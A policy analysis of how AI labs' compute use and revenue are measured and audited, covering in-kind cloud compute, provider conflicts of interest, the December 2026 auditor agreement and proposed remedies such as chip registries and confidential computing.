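Sales through a provider's marketplace can also make revenue ambiguous. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a lab's models on a cloud platform and the provider keeps $150 million. The lab's revenue is $600 million if it counts the full price and $450 million if it counts only its share. SB 53 refers to gross revenue, which favours the larger figure, but a lab that reports only the smaller one could argue that it is below the limit.

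In-kind pricing affects all of these measures except computation. That measure is still imperfect because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and Heim and colleagues recommended that governments keep reviewing the thresholds. But a regulator worried about lab funding arrangements should prefer to count operations and ask for the underlying chip-hours so that someone else can check the count.

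### What an auditor can see

A lab's financial auditor can read its cloud contracts, compare invoices with payments and ask the provider to confirm what the lab owes. The auditor can usually also obtain a report on the provider's billing controls from the provider's auditor. This evidence is enough to check the lab's debts, but it shows much less about how the lab used the machines, especially under a minimum spending commitment, because the lab pays the minimum whether the chips were training a model or idle.

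A safety auditor needs records from both the lab and the cloud provider. The lab can provide its models, test results and training logs, but the provider holds the records of which machines it assigned to the lab and which of its employees could access those machines. Without the provider's records, an auditor can check the training runs the lab lists but can't tell whether the list is complete.

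In-kind compute widens this gap. Suppose a lab's invoices show 80 million H100-hours and its logs account for all of them. Its provider also supplied 20 million free hours under a joint research programme and sent no invoice for them. By the ratio that Heim and colleagues used, those 20 million hours could provide about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model above the EU threshold. An auditor who checked only the invoices and the lab's own logs would miss the free hours, but the provider's allocation records would show them.

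On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list, although they develop their own models and host both of the leading independent labs. OpenAI has contracts worth $388 billion with the two companies. Anthropic owes them $157.2 billion in minimum payments, which is 56% of the minimum payments it owes the three big cloud providers.

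Despite the omission, an auditor of OpenAI can still ask Microsoft for records, but Microsoft has not committed under this agreement to supply them. Including both companies doesn't solve the problem either, because Google's auditor might see records of Anthropic's computing that Google's contract forbids it to pass to Anthropic's auditor. The government plans to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and these could require labs to secure access to their hosts' records. A lab could also write that right into its next hosting contract without waiting for a rule, and a provider that had invested billions in the lab would have little reason to refuse to release the lab's own data at its request.

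### Proposed remedies

Heim and colleagues suggested several safeguards for cases where the provider and the lab are partners or the same company. The simplest are government spot checks and a whistleblower protection scheme. Both would address the main weakness in their technical analysis, which rated billing records as very hard to falsify because customers can't alter them. But the provider can alter them, and its motives change when it owns part of the customer.

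They also raised the possibility of licensing providers, somewhat as governments license banks, with rules on their independence from customers. However, a government could hardly use its strongest sanction, suspending a licence, over one missing report if the company runs a large part of the economy's computing. The paper's alternative, making access to advanced chips depend on compliance, is more proportionate but weaker against Google and Amazon, which design their own. Licensing would also burden smaller cloud companies most, and the authors acknowledged that new requirements could strengthen the largest providers.

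Governments could use antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. This would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also cut off money and computing that labs have found hard to get elsewhere. A rule that kept a provider's reporting staff apart from its investment and model teams would be much less disruptive, but senior managers would still know how a report would affect the value of their shares.

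A chip registry, in which sellers report each transfer of advanced chips, would give regulators a total to compare with what providers declare. It would be particularly useful for Anthropic's newer arrangements, because the special purpose vehicles that own some of its TPUs would not have a cloud provider's records of daily use. A registry would show where the chips went, but the government would still need to learn from the data centre's operator how the lab used them.

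Confidential computing could let a lab prove to a regulator that it had run a safety test, without involving a cloud provider that competes with it or showing that provider its model. Some processors contain a sealed area that runs code the provider can't read, and the chip can produce a signed statement about what it ran. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in production.

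The regulator would have to trust the chip's maker instead of the cloud provider. That would help little in Anthropic's case, because all four companies whose chips it uses also own shares in it. An independent laboratory would need to examine the chips and the keys used to sign their statements.
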